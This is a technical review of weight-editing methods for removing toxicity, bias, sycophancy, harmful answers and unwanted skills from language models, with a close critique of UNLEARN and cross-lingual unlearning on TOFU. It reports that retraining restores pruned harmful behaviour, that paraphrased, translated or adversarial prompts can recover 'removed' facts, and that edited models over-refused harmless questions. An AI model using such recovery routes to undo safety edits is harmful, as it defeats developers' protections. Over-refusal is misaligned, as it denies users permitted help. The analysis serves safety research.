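ProFS was compared with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains a model to favour one of two responses. With 2,000 pairs, DPO lowered toxicity only to 36.3%, though it barely changed perplexity. ProFS used 500 pairs, and even 50 gave a large reduction. ProFS also still works when some pairs are mislabelled. Swapping the toxic and harmless sentences in a pair turns (0, 2, 0) into (0, −2, 0), which lies on the same line, so SVD finds the same direction. Swapping the sentences in half the pairs hardly affected ProFS but made DPO much less effective.

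Uppaal and colleagues cite earlier evidence that DPO teaches a model to avoid its toxic regions but leaves them intact, which makes the training easy to undo. ProFS instead deletes toxic directions from the weights, but only from the MLP output matrices in the upper layers, so the attention layers and the lower MLP layers can still write along those directions. More than half of the measured toxicity remained after the edit.

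Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, tried deleting the most toxic neurons. They silenced the 500 MLP output vectors that best matched a toxic direction, but toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model. They attribute this to the signs of the activations. A vector that promotes harmless words when its activation is positive may promote swear words when the activation is negative, so the remaining vectors can together produce what the deleted ones did. Selective pruning worked better in GPT-2 Large, but it removed attention neurons and chose them by their activity.

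Duan and colleagues also criticise ProFS for estimating its directions separately in each layer. In the lowest and highest layers of the models they examined, the leading direction was unrelated to toxicity. Their method, GLOSS, collects candidate directions from all layers, ranks them by how many offensive words they promote, and builds one subspace for the whole model. An earlier version, *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025), achieved lower toxicity than ProFS with a subspace that usually took up less than 1% of the available dimensions, but projecting that subspace out of every layer at once could seriously damage the model. Ranking by a list of offensive words also favours directions for swearing and might miss prejudice expressed in polite language.

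### Shifting weights along a probe direction

In *Model Surgery*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) found in their tests that implied prejudice was harder to remove. They first trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether a text is toxic. The probe was right about 90% of the time, and its weights give a toxic direction $w$.

Next, they look at the input vectors of the MLP neurons and select those that point most nearly opposite to $w$. These neurons tend to be off when the text is toxic. The edit adds a multiple of $w$ to each selected input vector $k$, so for an incoming vector $x$ the neuron now computes

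$$(k+\alpha w)\cdot x = k\cdot x+\alpha\,(w\cdot x)$$

The more toxic the activations look, the more strongly the edit activates these neurons, and their outputs push the text away from toxicity. If $x$ is at right angles to $w$, the edit has no effect. Wang and colleagues found that activations for mathematics and other general tasks were nearly at right angles to $w$, which helps explain why the model kept those abilities.

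The comparison with other methods used Llama 2 7B. RealToxicityPrompts provokes openly toxic text, while ToxiGen focuses on implied hate speech against groups. Lower scores are better on both. General ability is the average score on four tests.

| Method | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.4 | 79.1 | 35.9 |
| Task vector | 17.3 | 73.1 | 31.5 |
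| DPO | 8.5 | 68.7 | 35.6 |
| Model Surgery | 5.2 | 39.9 | 34.9 |

All three methods reduced open abuse far more than implied prejudice. In the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, Model Surgery lowered the score for open abuse from 43.5 to 11.8 but the score for implied prejudice only from 84.2 to 67.7, so much of the habit remained.

Two control experiments tested the direction and the choice of neurons separately. Adding $w$ to randomly chosen neurons still lowered the RealToxicityPrompts score to 15.0, but left ToxiGen at 74.5. Adding a random direction to the selected neurons lowered neither score much. So adding $w$ suppresses open abuse in almost any set of neurons, but the choice of neurons matters much more for implied prejudice.

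The edit can also distort what the model writes. Given a sentence in which a feminist berates a man, the original model had her call him a "sexist pig". At the strongest setting shown, the edited model had her call him a "suffering male artist", which is more polite but makes no sense.

Edits of this kind can also weaken safety behaviour that developers want to keep.

### Bias, sycophancy and harmful answers

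Since 2025, researchers have tried permanent edits on other habits, and some have tested whether the change carries over to new situations. In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 8B how much to offer a seller and varied only the seller's name. The model suggested prices 0.59 standard deviations lower for names that Americans associate with Black people. Ma and colleagues then switched off neurons that mattered a great deal for these names but less for names associated with white people.

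When Ma and colleagues chose the neurons using the same prompt, the gap almost vanished, shrinking to 0.07 in the other direction. The gap was 0.20 with neurons chosen from similar purchases and 0.37 with neurons chosen from other contexts, such as finance. In that last case, more than 60% of the bias remained. They conclude that the model represents racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in ways tied to each context. A developer who tests an edit only on the prompts used to build it would miss most of the remaining bias.

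Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing too readily with the user, raises a different problem. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, deleted single weights instead of whole neurons. If $\ell$ is the model's loss on a sycophantic answer, setting a weight $w$ to zero changes it by roughly

$$-w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

A large positive score means that deleting the weight should make the answer less likely. Computing the scores requires only first derivatives, so it is practical for large models. The method first protects the weights that matter most for ordinary answers, then deletes the 1,000 highest-scoring weights among the rest.

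After the edit, Llama 3.1 8B gave up a correct answer under pressure from the user on 37.5% of questions, down from 57.4%. Deleting 1,000 random weights of similar size had no effect. The improvement carried over to new wordings and a new set of questions, and general ability hardly changed.

But the edit also made the model less likely to accept good corrections. Shapira and colleagues measured how far a claim moved the model's log-odds, a measure of how strongly it favours an answer. The effect of a correct answer from a reliable source fell from 6.14 before the edit to 2.86 afterwards. The effect of a user's wrong answer fell less, from 5.59 to 3.63. In Qwen 2.5 7B, both effects also fell, but the effect of wrong answers fell proportionally more. The edit seems to have weakened a general tendency to use new information, which includes this kind of sycophancy. It did little to reduce excessive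 praise for users' work or validation of their opinions, which may be separate habits even though they are also called sycophancy.

Noël locates sycophancy more narrowly in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, finding that in ten of eleven open models it depended on the leading SVD directions of a single MLP matrix. Shrinking the leading direction made the models less sycophantic on forced-choice questions, though shrinking it too far harmed other abilities. A model that had merely become stubborn would also score well on such questions, so tests should also measure whether the model still changes its answers when it should, as Shapira and colleagues advise.

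Harmful answers are the clearest case of a habit that can be separated from knowledge. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of weight deletion on models with up to 32 billion weights. Deleting between 5 and 10 weights in every million greatly reduced harmful answers and left most general abilities intact. However, the models refused harmless questions more often, for instance about finance.

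Different kinds of harmful answers had a large shared component in the weights, unlike the racial bias in Llama 3. Removing weights that Orgad and colleagues found using only requests for malware also reduced hate speech. Safety training may be one reason, since harmful answers were much easier to separate from other abilities in models that had been through it. A related experiment deleted a small set of weights to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad advice makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. Deleting the weights before this training reduced the wider misbehaviour, but the model still learned to give the bad advice.

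After the main edit, the models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were dangerous. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, though some had the right form without usable content, so most of the knowledge had stayed in the weights. When Orgad and colleagues tried the same method on factual knowledge, they could not separate it from the model's other abilities. Their edit may suit a company that controls its model and wants it to keep recognising danger, but it offers much less protection once other people have the weights and can retrain them.

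## How does UNLEARN remove a task, and how well does it work?

UNLEARN subtracts a trained matrix from the weights, much as task arithmetic subtracts a task vector. It is designed to remove a whole skill, such as solving mathematics problems, without damaging a similar one. Separating similar skills proved difficult with neuron pruning.

Lizzo and Heck (2024) proposed UNLEARN in a preprint, *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models*, largely as a way to delete private data. In the published version, which has the same title, Lizzo and Heck (2025) instead argue that some language models can now use calculators and search engines, so part of what their weights store may be redundant and a developer might want to remove it. In both versions, they test the method only on skills, not on private data.

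### Training a matrix on the unwanted task

The first step produces a task matrix $T$ for every weight matrix in the attention layers. As Lizzo and Heck describe it, they discard the model's pretrained weights and fill all the layers with random numbers. They train the first layer on examples of the unwanted task while the other layers stay frozen, and stop when its predictions on a separate set of examples no longer improve. Then they freeze that layer, train the next one, and so on to the last. At each layer, training maximises the probability of the correct answer $y$ to a question $x$, token by token:

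$$\max_{T}\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log P_{T}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Lizzo and Heck assume that a single task needs only a few directions, so they give $T$ a low rank by writing it as a product, $T=FG$. For a layer of width $n$, $F$ is $n \times k$ and $G$ is $k \times n$. Most of their experiments use $k=16$. At a width of 8,192 with $k=16$, $F$ and $G$ together have about 262,000 entries, compared with 67 million in a full matrix.

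This form comes from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular way to fine-tune a model by training a low-rank matrix that is added to each frozen weight matrix. Following the original LoRA work, UNLEARN changes only the attention layers. It leaves the MLP layers unchanged, although many researchers think those layers store the model's facts.

Lizzo and Heck say that UNLEARN needs neither the original training data nor retraining. It doesn't retrain the model itself, but it does train a new matrix for every attention matrix in the model, and this takes plenty of examples of the task. In their experiments, they used 60% of each dataset to train these matrices, 20% to decide when to stop and 20% for the final test.

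### Protecting a similar task

Subtracting $T$ can harm any other task that relies on the same directions. To protect a similar task, Lizzo and Heck train a second matrix, $T_o$, on that task and take out of $T$ whatever the two have in common. They call this subspace discrimination. An SVD gives the singular vectors of each matrix, which are the directions of its rank-one pieces. For each singular vector $s_k$ of $T$, they remove its components along the singular vectors $o_j$ of $T_o$:

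$$s'_k=s_k-\sum_{j}\frac{s_k\cdot o_j}{o_j\cdot o_j}\,o_j$$

This is a variation on Gram-Schmidt orthogonalisation, the textbook procedure for making vectors perpendicular to one another. Combining the new vectors with the original sizes of the pieces gives the orthogonalised matrix $T'$. The edit is then

$$W'=W-\alpha T'-(1-\alpha)T$$

where the smoothing factor $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The preprint has no smoothing factor and compares only the two extremes, subtracting $T$ or subtracting $T'$.

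The formula is easier to interpret in another form:

$$W'=W-T'-(1-\alpha)(T-T')$$

The edit always subtracts all of $T'$, the part unique to the unwanted task. The smoothing factor $\alpha$ sets the fraction of the shared part, $T-T'$, that the edit leaves in place. Suppose $T$ gives the output (3, 4) for one input, and the similar task uses the output direction (1, 0). Orthogonalisation removes the shared part, (3, 0), and leaves the unique part, (0, 4). With $\alpha=0.75$, the edit subtracts (0.75, 4), which is all of the unique part and a quarter of the shared part.

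The subtracted vector has also shrunk from a length of 5 to about 4.07, because removing a component always shortens a vector and the formula does not restore its length. So raising $\alpha$ makes the edit weaker as well as more selective, and the similar task might benefit just because the edit is weaker. Lizzo and Heck could have checked this by subtracting a scaled-down $T$ without orthogonalising it, but neither version reports such a test.

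The paper is also unclear about which singular vectors UNLEARN orthogonalises, since every matrix has one set for inputs and another for outputs. Orthogonalising the input vectors protects the similar task more directly, because it helps the edit map that task's inputs to zero. If UNLEARN orthogonalises only the output vectors, as in the toy example, the edit no longer changes the layer's output along the similar task's output directions, but it can still change how the layer responds to that task's inputs.

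To protect several tasks at once, UNLEARN adds their matrices together and uses the sum as $T_o$. The sum usually covers the directions of all the tasks, but it doesn't protect any parts that cancel out.

### Removing school mathematics from Llama 2 70B

In their main experiment, Lizzo and Heck tried to remove Llama 2 70B's ability to solve GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school-level word problems, while keeping its performance on "arithmetic", a similar task made up of plain sums. They compared UNLEARN with three methods that retrain the model: gradient ascent, Knowledge Unlearning (KU), which is based on the same idea, and Knowledge Gap Alignment (KGA), which trains the model to treat the forget set like text it has never seen.

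| Version | GSM8K (to be removed) | Arithmetic (to be kept) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.483 | 0.991 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.052 | 0.574 |
| KGA | 0.136 | 0.682 |
| KU | 0.043 | 0.487 |
| UNLEARN, $\alpha=0$ | 0.017 | 0.633 |
| UNLEARN, $\alpha=0.25$ | 0.041 | 0.692 |
| UNLEARN, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.046 | 0.781 |
| UNLEARN, $\alpha=0.75$ | 0.045 | 0.878 |
| UNLEARN, $\alpha=1$ | 0.087 | 0.956 |

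With no protection for arithmetic ($\alpha=0$), the GSM8K score fell by 96% and the arithmetic score by 36%. (Lizzo and Heck's text gives the arithmetic drop as 33%, which doesn't match their table.) At $\alpha=0.75$, the scores fell by 91% and 11%. KU lowered the GSM8K score by about as much but halved the arithmetic score. Full protection preserved nearly all of the arithmetic score, but the model also kept 18% of its GSM8K score.

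UNLEARN beat gradient ascent and KU on both tests even at $\alpha=0$, so orthogonalisation can't be the only source of its advantage. But the comparison is a little unfair to the older methods, because it includes only one setting for each of them and five for UNLEARN. Gradient ascent does more damage the longer it runs, so a shorter run might have preserved more arithmetic ability. The comparison also omits plain task arithmetic, the method most similar to UNLEARN.

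The GSM8K scores may also make the removal look more complete than it is. Most of the problems take several steps, and one mistake usually makes the final answer wrong. If every problem took four independent steps, a score of 0.483 would mean the model gets each step right 83% of the time, and a score of 0.045 would mean 46%. A 91% fall in the score could therefore come from a fall of about 45% in accuracy on each step.

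Lizzo and Heck also ran five tests that have little to do with mathematics, including the general exam MMLU and a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative. The largest drop on any of these at $\alpha=0$ was 2.6%. They report no repeated runs, and the film-review score varied between 0.932 and 0.951 with no pattern as $\alpha$ changed, so differences of about 0.02 are probably noise. The MMLU average barely changed, but only a few of its 57 subjects are mathematical, so even a large loss in those would have little effect on the average.

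### Two kinds of question answering

UNLEARN did best on two question-answering tests. NarrativeQA asks about books and film scripts, and NaturalQuestions uses questions people typed into Google. Lizzo and Heck removed a model's ability to do each task in turn while trying to preserve its ability to do the other.

| Version | NarrativeQA (to be removed) | NaturalQuestions (to be kept) | NaturalQuestions (to be removed) | NarrativeQA (to be kept) |
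|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.778 | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.778 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.094 | 0.415 | 0.184 | 0.483 |
| KGA | 0.183 | 0.229 | 0.243 | 0.501 |
| KU | 0.163 | 0.329 | 0.113 | 0.416 |
| UNLEARN, $\alpha=0$ | 0.118 | 0.263 | 0.142 | 0.419 |
| UNLEARN, $\alpha=1$ | 0.135 | 0.628 | 0.147 | 0.703 |

Here full protection barely weakened the removal of the target task. When NarrativeQA was the target, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 increased its score only from 0.118 to 0.135, while the NaturalQuestions score recovered from 0.263 to 0.628. None of the older methods came close to this combination of scores.

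The result also suggests that the task matrices of similar tasks overlap. A random direction in a space of 8,192 dimensions has on average only 0.2% of its squared length inside a given 16-dimensional subspace, so if the matrices for the two tests had been unrelated, orthogonalising one against the other would have changed almost nothing.

UNLEARN removes less of NarrativeQA than its score implies. At $\alpha=1$, the part NarrativeQA shares with NaturalQuestions stays in the model, since NaturalQuestions needs it. NarrativeQA still fails, presumably because it also needs its unique part, so restoring that part alone might bring the skill back. Neither version of the work includes a relearning test, so the scores show only that the model no longer displays the skill.

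### How small can the matrix be?

Lizzo and Heck repeated the question-answering experiment with ranks from 1 to 32. A task matrix of rank one lowered the NarrativeQA score from 0.778 to 0.167, and rank four lowered it to 0.128. Ranks above four brought no further improvement. The NaturalQuestions score stayed at about 0.6 throughout. So removing a skill seems to require very few directions in each attention matrix. The skill itself may occupy more, because damaging one essential part can be enough to make it fail.

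They conclude from this test that UNLEARN could make models smaller. At a width of $n=5{,}120$ and rank $k=4$, the factors $F$ and $G$ hold $2kn$ numbers, or 0.16% of the $n^2$ in a full matrix. They infer that removing one task saves 0.16% of the parameters and removing 66 unrelated tasks would save 10%.

This doesn't follow, because $W-T$ is still a full table of $n^2$ numbers, and a model that uses it takes up as much memory as before. Even if the subtraction lowered the rank of the matrix by four, which it need not do, there would be almost nothing to save. A square matrix of width $n$ and rank $r$ has $r(2n-r)$ free parameters, and for $r=n-4$ that comes to

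$$(n-4)(n+4)=n^2-16$$

The saving would be 16 numbers out of many millions. The width of 5,120 is also wrong, because that is the width of the smaller Llama 2 13B. Llama 2 70B has a width of 8,192, which would make the claimed saving per task 0.10%.

### When one skill contains the other

UNLEARN failed when Lizzo and Heck reversed the first experiment and tried to remove arithmetic while keeping GSM8K.

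| Version | Arithmetic (to be removed) | GSM8K (to be kept) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.991 | 0.483 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.084 | 0.215 |
| KGA | 0.017 | 0.105 |
| KU | 0.063 | 0.183 |
| UNLEARN, $\alpha=0$ | 0.028 | 0.087 |
| UNLEARN, $\alpha=0.25$ | 0.229 | 0.214 |
| UNLEARN, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.462 | 0.277 |
| UNLEARN, $\alpha=0.75$ | 0.628 | 0.363 |
| UNLEARN, $\alpha=1$ | 0.825 | 0.461 |

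At every setting, the model either lost both skills or kept much of both. The older methods were slightly better here. Gradient ascent lowered GSM8K performance as much as UNLEARN did at $\alpha=0.25$, but it removed much more of the arithmetic skill. KGA beat UNLEARN at $\alpha=0$ on both tests.

Lizzo and Heck explain that word problems involve sums, so the subspace for arithmetic lies inside the subspace for GSM8K. For example, if arithmetic uses the direction (1, 0, 0) and GSM8K uses both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), removing the arithmetic direction from GSM8K leaves (0, 1, 0), which the edit can delete without affecting arithmetic. If arithmetic is the task to be unlearned, removing both GSM8K directions from it leaves nothing, so $T'=0$ and the edit doesn't change the model.

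The real overlap can't be quite complete. A table in Lizzo and Heck's preprint shows arithmetic falling from 0.991 to 0.825 with orthogonalisation, although they write that neither score fell. Orthogonalisation therefore left something unique to arithmetic to subtract.

Probably no method could have succeeded at this task as Lizzo and Heck set it, because a model that can't add will get most word problems wrong, however well it understands them. If the model is meant to use a calculator for arithmetic, the fair test is to give it one and see whether it can still solve GSM8K. Lizzo and Heck didn't do this, though they acknowledge that knowledge differs from the tests that measure it.

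*QR-Erase* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) reports much better results on the same kind of problem. Its method replaces the SVD with a faster decomposition, which cuts the time for that step by about two thirds and has little effect on the scores. The small effect on scores is expected because QR-Erase subtracts $(I-P)T$, where $P$ is the projection onto the output directions of the task to be kept. This matrix is the same however one decomposes $T$, as long as no part of $T$ is dropped.

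The bigger change is to edit only the layers where the task matrix is larger than average. When UNLEARN edited every layer of Llama 3 70B, the arithmetic score fell only from 0.995 to 0.828. When it edited just the selected layers, the score fell to 0.201, while the score on MATH, a related mathematics test, fell from 0.505 to 0.484. If this result holds up, selecting layers largely solves the problem of overlapping tasks.

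This result is hard to explain, however, because subtracting the same matrices from fewer layers would normally remove less of the skill, yet here it removed far more. Lizzo and Heck point out that arithmetic and MATH are concentrated in partly different layers, which could explain why MATH survives but not why arithmetic suffers so much more. Nobody has explained the effect, but it may be real, since a similar jump occurred when they removed individual recordings from a speech model. Accuracy on those recordings was 53.1% after UNLEARN edited all layers and 16.5% after it edited only the selected ones.

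The comparison with older methods in *QR-Erase* adds little independent evidence. It gives twelve scores for gradient ascent, KGA, KU and the original UNLEARN in Llama 3. Eleven of them equal the 2025 scores for Llama 2 multiplied by the ratio between the two models' scores before any edit. For example, UNLEARN had lowered Llama 2's GSM8K score from 0.483 to 0.461. Scaling that result to Llama 3's starting score of 0.505 on MATH gives 0.482, exactly the score in the new table. New measurements on a different model and a different mathematics test would be unlikely to match this closely. The scores for the selected-layer edits have no earlier counterpart, so they cannot be checked this way.

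### Subtraction is not projection

UNLEARN's formula uses subtraction, although Lizzo and Heck often describe the method as a projection. The two operations generally give different results. In their survey, they write that the weights are "projected onto" the task matrices, and in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a study of whether removal carries over between languages, they call UNLEARN a "subspace-projection" method.

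Suppose the original layer answers some input with (3, 1), and that the unwanted task uses the output direction (1, 2). Projection leaves (2, −1), which is at right angles to that direction. The result of subtraction depends on the size of $T$:

| Output of $T$ | Output after subtraction | Component left along (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | (2.5, 0) | half of the original |
| (1, 2) | (2, −1) | none |
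| (2, 4) | (1, −3) | as large as the original, but reversed |

Subtraction gives the same result as projection only in the middle row. Projection can also be written as a subtraction, $W'=W-UU^{\top}W$, where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors along the unwanted output directions. But the matrix it subtracts is computed from $W$ itself, so it always has the right size. UNLEARN gets $T$ from separate training, which doesn't guarantee that $T$ equals $UU^{\top}W$. Task arithmetic can correct a wrong size by adjusting $\lambda$, but UNLEARN has no such setting, because the coefficients of $T'$ and $T$ always add up to one.

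UNLEARN also lacks the guarantee that projection gives for every input, so researchers have to measure its effect task by task.

### Why should the matrix match the model?

Subtracting $T$ from $W$ makes sense only if the two use the same directions for the same purposes, which they normally wouldn't when $T$ comes from a network trained from random weights. Swapping the first two numbers in every token vector of a model, and rearranging all its weight matrices to match, changes the weights but not the predictions. Every network has a vast number of such equivalent versions, and there is no reason why training from random weights should arrive at the one the pretrained model uses. Keeping the pretrained table that turns tokens into vectors might make the two networks use the same directions, but Lizzo and Heck don't mention doing so.

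It is also doubtful that the randomly initialised network could learn the task at all. Its training set for GSM8K contained about 5,100 problems. Llama 2 70B, which had trained on two trillion tokens of text, solved fewer than half of the test problems. Lizzo and Heck don't report how well the network made of task matrices performs by itself.

If $T$ were unrelated to the pretrained weights, subtracting it would only add noise. The natural control is to subtract a random matrix of the same rank and size, as Ilharco and colleagues did with a random task vector, but neither version of UNLEARN reports one. The results for other tasks are a partial substitute. Subtracting the matrices for either question-answering test left GSM8K scores between 0.460 and 0.482, close to the original 0.483. Subtracting the matrices for either mathematics test left NarrativeQA scores between 0.749 and 0.773, compared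 with 0.778 originally. Lizzo and Heck don't report the sizes of the matrices, which may have differed, but the harm clearly depends on which task a matrix was trained on.

This is good evidence that UNLEARN is selective, and it makes the random-weights explanation harder to believe. Noise would harm all the tasks to some extent or affect none of them. For $T$ to harm one task without harming the others, it must line up with directions that the pretrained model uses for that task.

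The same puzzle arises with LEARN, a companion method that adds a task matrix in order to teach a skill:

$$W'=W+T'$$

Lizzo and Heck tested LEARN with Llama 2 7B on LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning. The average score rose from 48.0 to 67.0, compared with 66.8 for ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, and the two methods were within 1.3 points of each other in each of the five categories. LoRA trains its matrix to work in combination with the pretrained weights, so such close agreement is very surprising if LEARN trains its matrix in a network without them. Lizzo and Heck add that other tasks were hardly affected, but give no figures.

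A simpler explanation is that $T$ was trained on top of the pretrained model after all. Lizzo and Heck's later papers conflict on this point. *QR-Erase* (August 2026) states that UNLEARN builds its task matrices by LoRA fine-tuning, but *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (October 2026) again describes training from random weights.

The results are much easier to understand if the LoRA description is right. UNLEARN would then be a form of task arithmetic that uses low-rank matrices in the attention layers and adds a step to protect similar tasks. Its matrix $T$ would be a change that makes the pretrained model better at the task, so subtracting it could well make the model worse at it. But $T$ would contain only what the extra training added, so much of the skill that the model already had could remain in the weights after the subtraction.

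## Does a fact removed in one language stay removed in others?

A model that learned a fact from English text can often state it in Spanish or Hindi. If a developer removes the fact using English examples and tests only in English, people who ask in another language may still get the answer. Lu and Koehn, in *Learn and Unlearn*, found that false information spreads between a model's languages whichever language it came from, and that standard unlearning with English data doesn't stop the spread. Three studies from 2026 use translations of the same test to measure how far a removal spreads between languages.

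### A test built on invented authors

The test is *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), for which Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. No model could have read about these people before, so researchers know exactly where a model's knowledge of them comes from. They fine-tune a model on all 200 authors and then try to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). They also fine-tune a second copy of the original model on only the authors to be kept. If the removal is perfect, the first model should behave like this "retain model".

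For each question about a removed author, TOFU compares the probability of wrong answers with that of the right one. Longer answers are naturally less probable, so it first adjusts for length. If the model gives an answer of $k$ tokens the probability $P$, the adjusted probability is $s=P^{1/k}$. The comparison is then

$$R=\frac{\text{average of } s \text{ over the wrong answers}}{s \text{ for a paraphrase of the right answer}}$$

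One invented author, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction, and a wrong answer says that she writes romance. If the adjusted probabilities are 0.6 for the right answer and 0.15 for the wrong ones, the "truth ratio" is 0.15/0.6, or 0.25. The ratio should be higher in a model that has never read about her.

TOFU then compares the truth ratios of the edited model with those of the retain model, using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The test looks for the cut-off value at which the two models differ most. For example, 40% of the edited model's truth ratios might lie below 0.5, compared with 30% of the retain model's, which is a gap of 10 percentage points. If $D$ is the largest such gap and there are $n$ questions, the formula that Maini and colleagues give works out at

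$$p\approx 2e^{-nD^2}$$

This p-value is the forget quality. A low value means that the two models are clearly different, so the removal has failed.

In their January 2026 study, Lizzo and Heck write that forget quality compares the edited model with the original, but in their October paper they write that it compares the edited model with one trained only on the retain set, which matches the TOFU paper. The January description can't be what they did, because an unedited model would then get a perfect score of 1, and theirs score around $10^{-15}$.

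### Why a high p-value doesn't prove that two models are equal

Lizzo and Heck count a removal as successful if $p$ is above 0.1. Their October paper attributes this threshold to TOFU, but Maini and colleagues use 0.05. A p-value above either threshold means only that the test did not detect a difference, which is more likely when there are fewer questions. Two models can differ by almost 9 percentage points and still pass at 0.1 with the 400 questions of the 10% forget set, and by 27 points with the 40 questions of the 1% set.

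For example, the unedited Llama 3 has a p-value of 0.001 on the 1% set and about $10^{-21}$ on the 10% set, although the formula gives a slightly larger gap on the 1% set (43 points against 35).

A model can also pass because it is broken. Maini and colleagues warn that a model that writes gibberish may give right and wrong answers similar probabilities, and so look like the retain model. TOFU therefore also reports model utility, which combines nine measurements on the kept authors, real authors and general facts. A low p-value doesn't prove that the model still knows the answers, either. In Lizzo and Heck's tests, gradient ascent reduced Llama 3's utility to zero, yet its forget quality was about $10^{-22}$. The model differed from the retain model, but probably not because it remembered more.

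*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that forget quality depends heavily on whether the reference answers are the originals or paraphrases, and argues for comparing the models' whole output distributions instead.

### Seven languages and scripts

For the January study, Lizzo and Heck translated TOFU into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and also wrote the Hindi and Chinese versions in Latin letters, making seven variants with the English original. They tested three generations of Llama (2, 3 and 4), three models from the company Mistral (Mistral, Mixtral and Magistral), and Aya 23, a model designed to be multilingual. Each time, they removed the 10% forget set in one language and tested the model in the others.

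They compared UNLEARN with six methods that use further training. Three are gradient ascent and two variants of it that also protect the retain set. The fourth, preference optimisation, teaches the model to say that it doesn't know. The last two are negative preference optimisation (NPO), a gentler method related to gradient ascent, and FLAT, which adjusts the loss using only the forget set.

When the fictitious authors were removed in English and the models were tested in English, only UNLEARN scored above 0.1 in Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23. But FLAT scored between 0.069 and 0.084, which would pass at TOFU's threshold of 0.05, and it preserved slightly more utility than UNLEARN in all three models. The difference between the methods is much larger across languages. When Llama 3 was unlearned in English and tested in Spanish, UNLEARN scored 0.197 and FLAT about $10^{-12}$.

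The table gives UNLEARN's results for Llama 3 after removal in English. The gaps come from putting the p-values into the formula above, with 400 questions.

| Test language | p after removal | Largest gap, before and after | Utility, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 29 → 7 points | 0.62 → 0.60 |
| Spanish | 0.197 | 27 → 8 | 0.59 → 0.51 |
| Italian | 0.249 | 31 → 7 | 0.61 → 0.52 |
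| Hindi, Latin letters | 0.174 | 26 → 8 | 0.53 → 0.41 |
| Hindi, native script | 0.0396 | 31 → 10 | 0.41 → 0.28 |

By Lizzo and Heck's criterion, the removal succeeds in four of the five cases and fails in native-script Hindi. The failure seems only partial, because about two thirds of the difference from the retain model disappeared. However, the model also lost almost a third of its utility in native-script Hindi, so some of the apparent forgetting may be general damage to its Hindi.

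Transfer was weaker in the opposite direction. Removal in native-script Hindi passed the test in Hindi (p = 0.154) but failed in English (p = 0.00165) and Italian (p < 0.000001), where a gap of 19 points remained. Removal in romanised Hindi transferred better and just passed in English (p = 0.112). Script therefore seems to matter separately from language, perhaps because the model splits the same words into different tokens in each script.

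Bad translations are an unlikely explanation. Bilingual reviewers checked 400 examples in each variant and approved 96.5% of those in native-script Hindi and 94.25% of those in romanised Hindi, yet transfer was better in romanised Hindi.

Removal did not transfer between English and Spanish in the two oldest models, Llama 2 and Mistral. Lizzo and Heck say this is because neither model knows much Spanish. That explanation fits Llama 2, which scored 0.05 for utility in Spanish, but not Mistral, which scored 0.65 in both languages.

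They also tried removing the authors in every language except the test language. They report that this always worked better than removal in just one of those languages, but their table has an exception. For Aya 23 tested in Spanish, removal in all the other languages scored 0.165, while removal in English alone scored 0.248.

Some of these numbers need checking before they are relied on. The January paper gives UNLEARN's English score in Mixtral as 0.334 in two tables and 0.215 in another, and the October paper gives 0.215. Both values pass, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion. Lizzo and Heck conclude that removal transfers better in newer models, but all nine of Magistral's scores for English, Spanish and Italian are exactly 0.010 higher than Mixtral's. Gradient difference, one of the older methods, also has almost identical scores in Mixtral and Aya 23 on three English and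 Spanish tests, including a utility of 0.4914 in both. Separate measurements of different models would be very unlikely to match this closely or differ by a constant amount.

### Removing what the languages share

Lizzo and Heck think that language models store a fact partly in a form common to all languages, which they call an interlingua, and partly in forms specific to each language. To test this, they trained UNLEARN's task matrices separately for each language, then used UNLEARN's orthogonalisation step to split them into a shared subspace and a remainder for each language.

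When Lizzo and Heck removed the subspace shared across languages, the model passed the forgetting test in every language and kept most of its utility. Removing only the remainder specific to one language made the model pass in that language alone, with a small loss of utility there and little or no forgetting in the others. They present these results only as a plot and don't compare them with removing random directions of the same size.

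If the results hold up, they suggest that the model needs both parts to answer in a given language. They also show that testing in only one language can be misleading. A model without the Hindi remainder could pass a removal test in Hindi but still answer the same questions in English, because the fact would still be in the weights and the model would only have lost the ability to retrieve it in Hindi.

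### Forgetting on a benchmark is not privacy

This is the central argument of the October paper, in which Lizzo and Heck distinguish two claims that researchers often conflate. Behavioural forgetting means that a model does not disclose the information when asked a particular set of test questions. Inaccessibility is a limited form of non-recoverability, in which nobody can extract the information by any of a specified set of methods, which they call access paths. These include paraphrases, translations, different scripts, images, encoded questions and deliberate attacks.

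They propose that benchmarks test removal at three levels:

1. The original questions about the removed material, which is what most benchmarks use now.
2. The same questions in other forms that keep the meaning, such as paraphrases and translations.
3. Deliberate attempts at recovery, including specially constructed prompts and further training.

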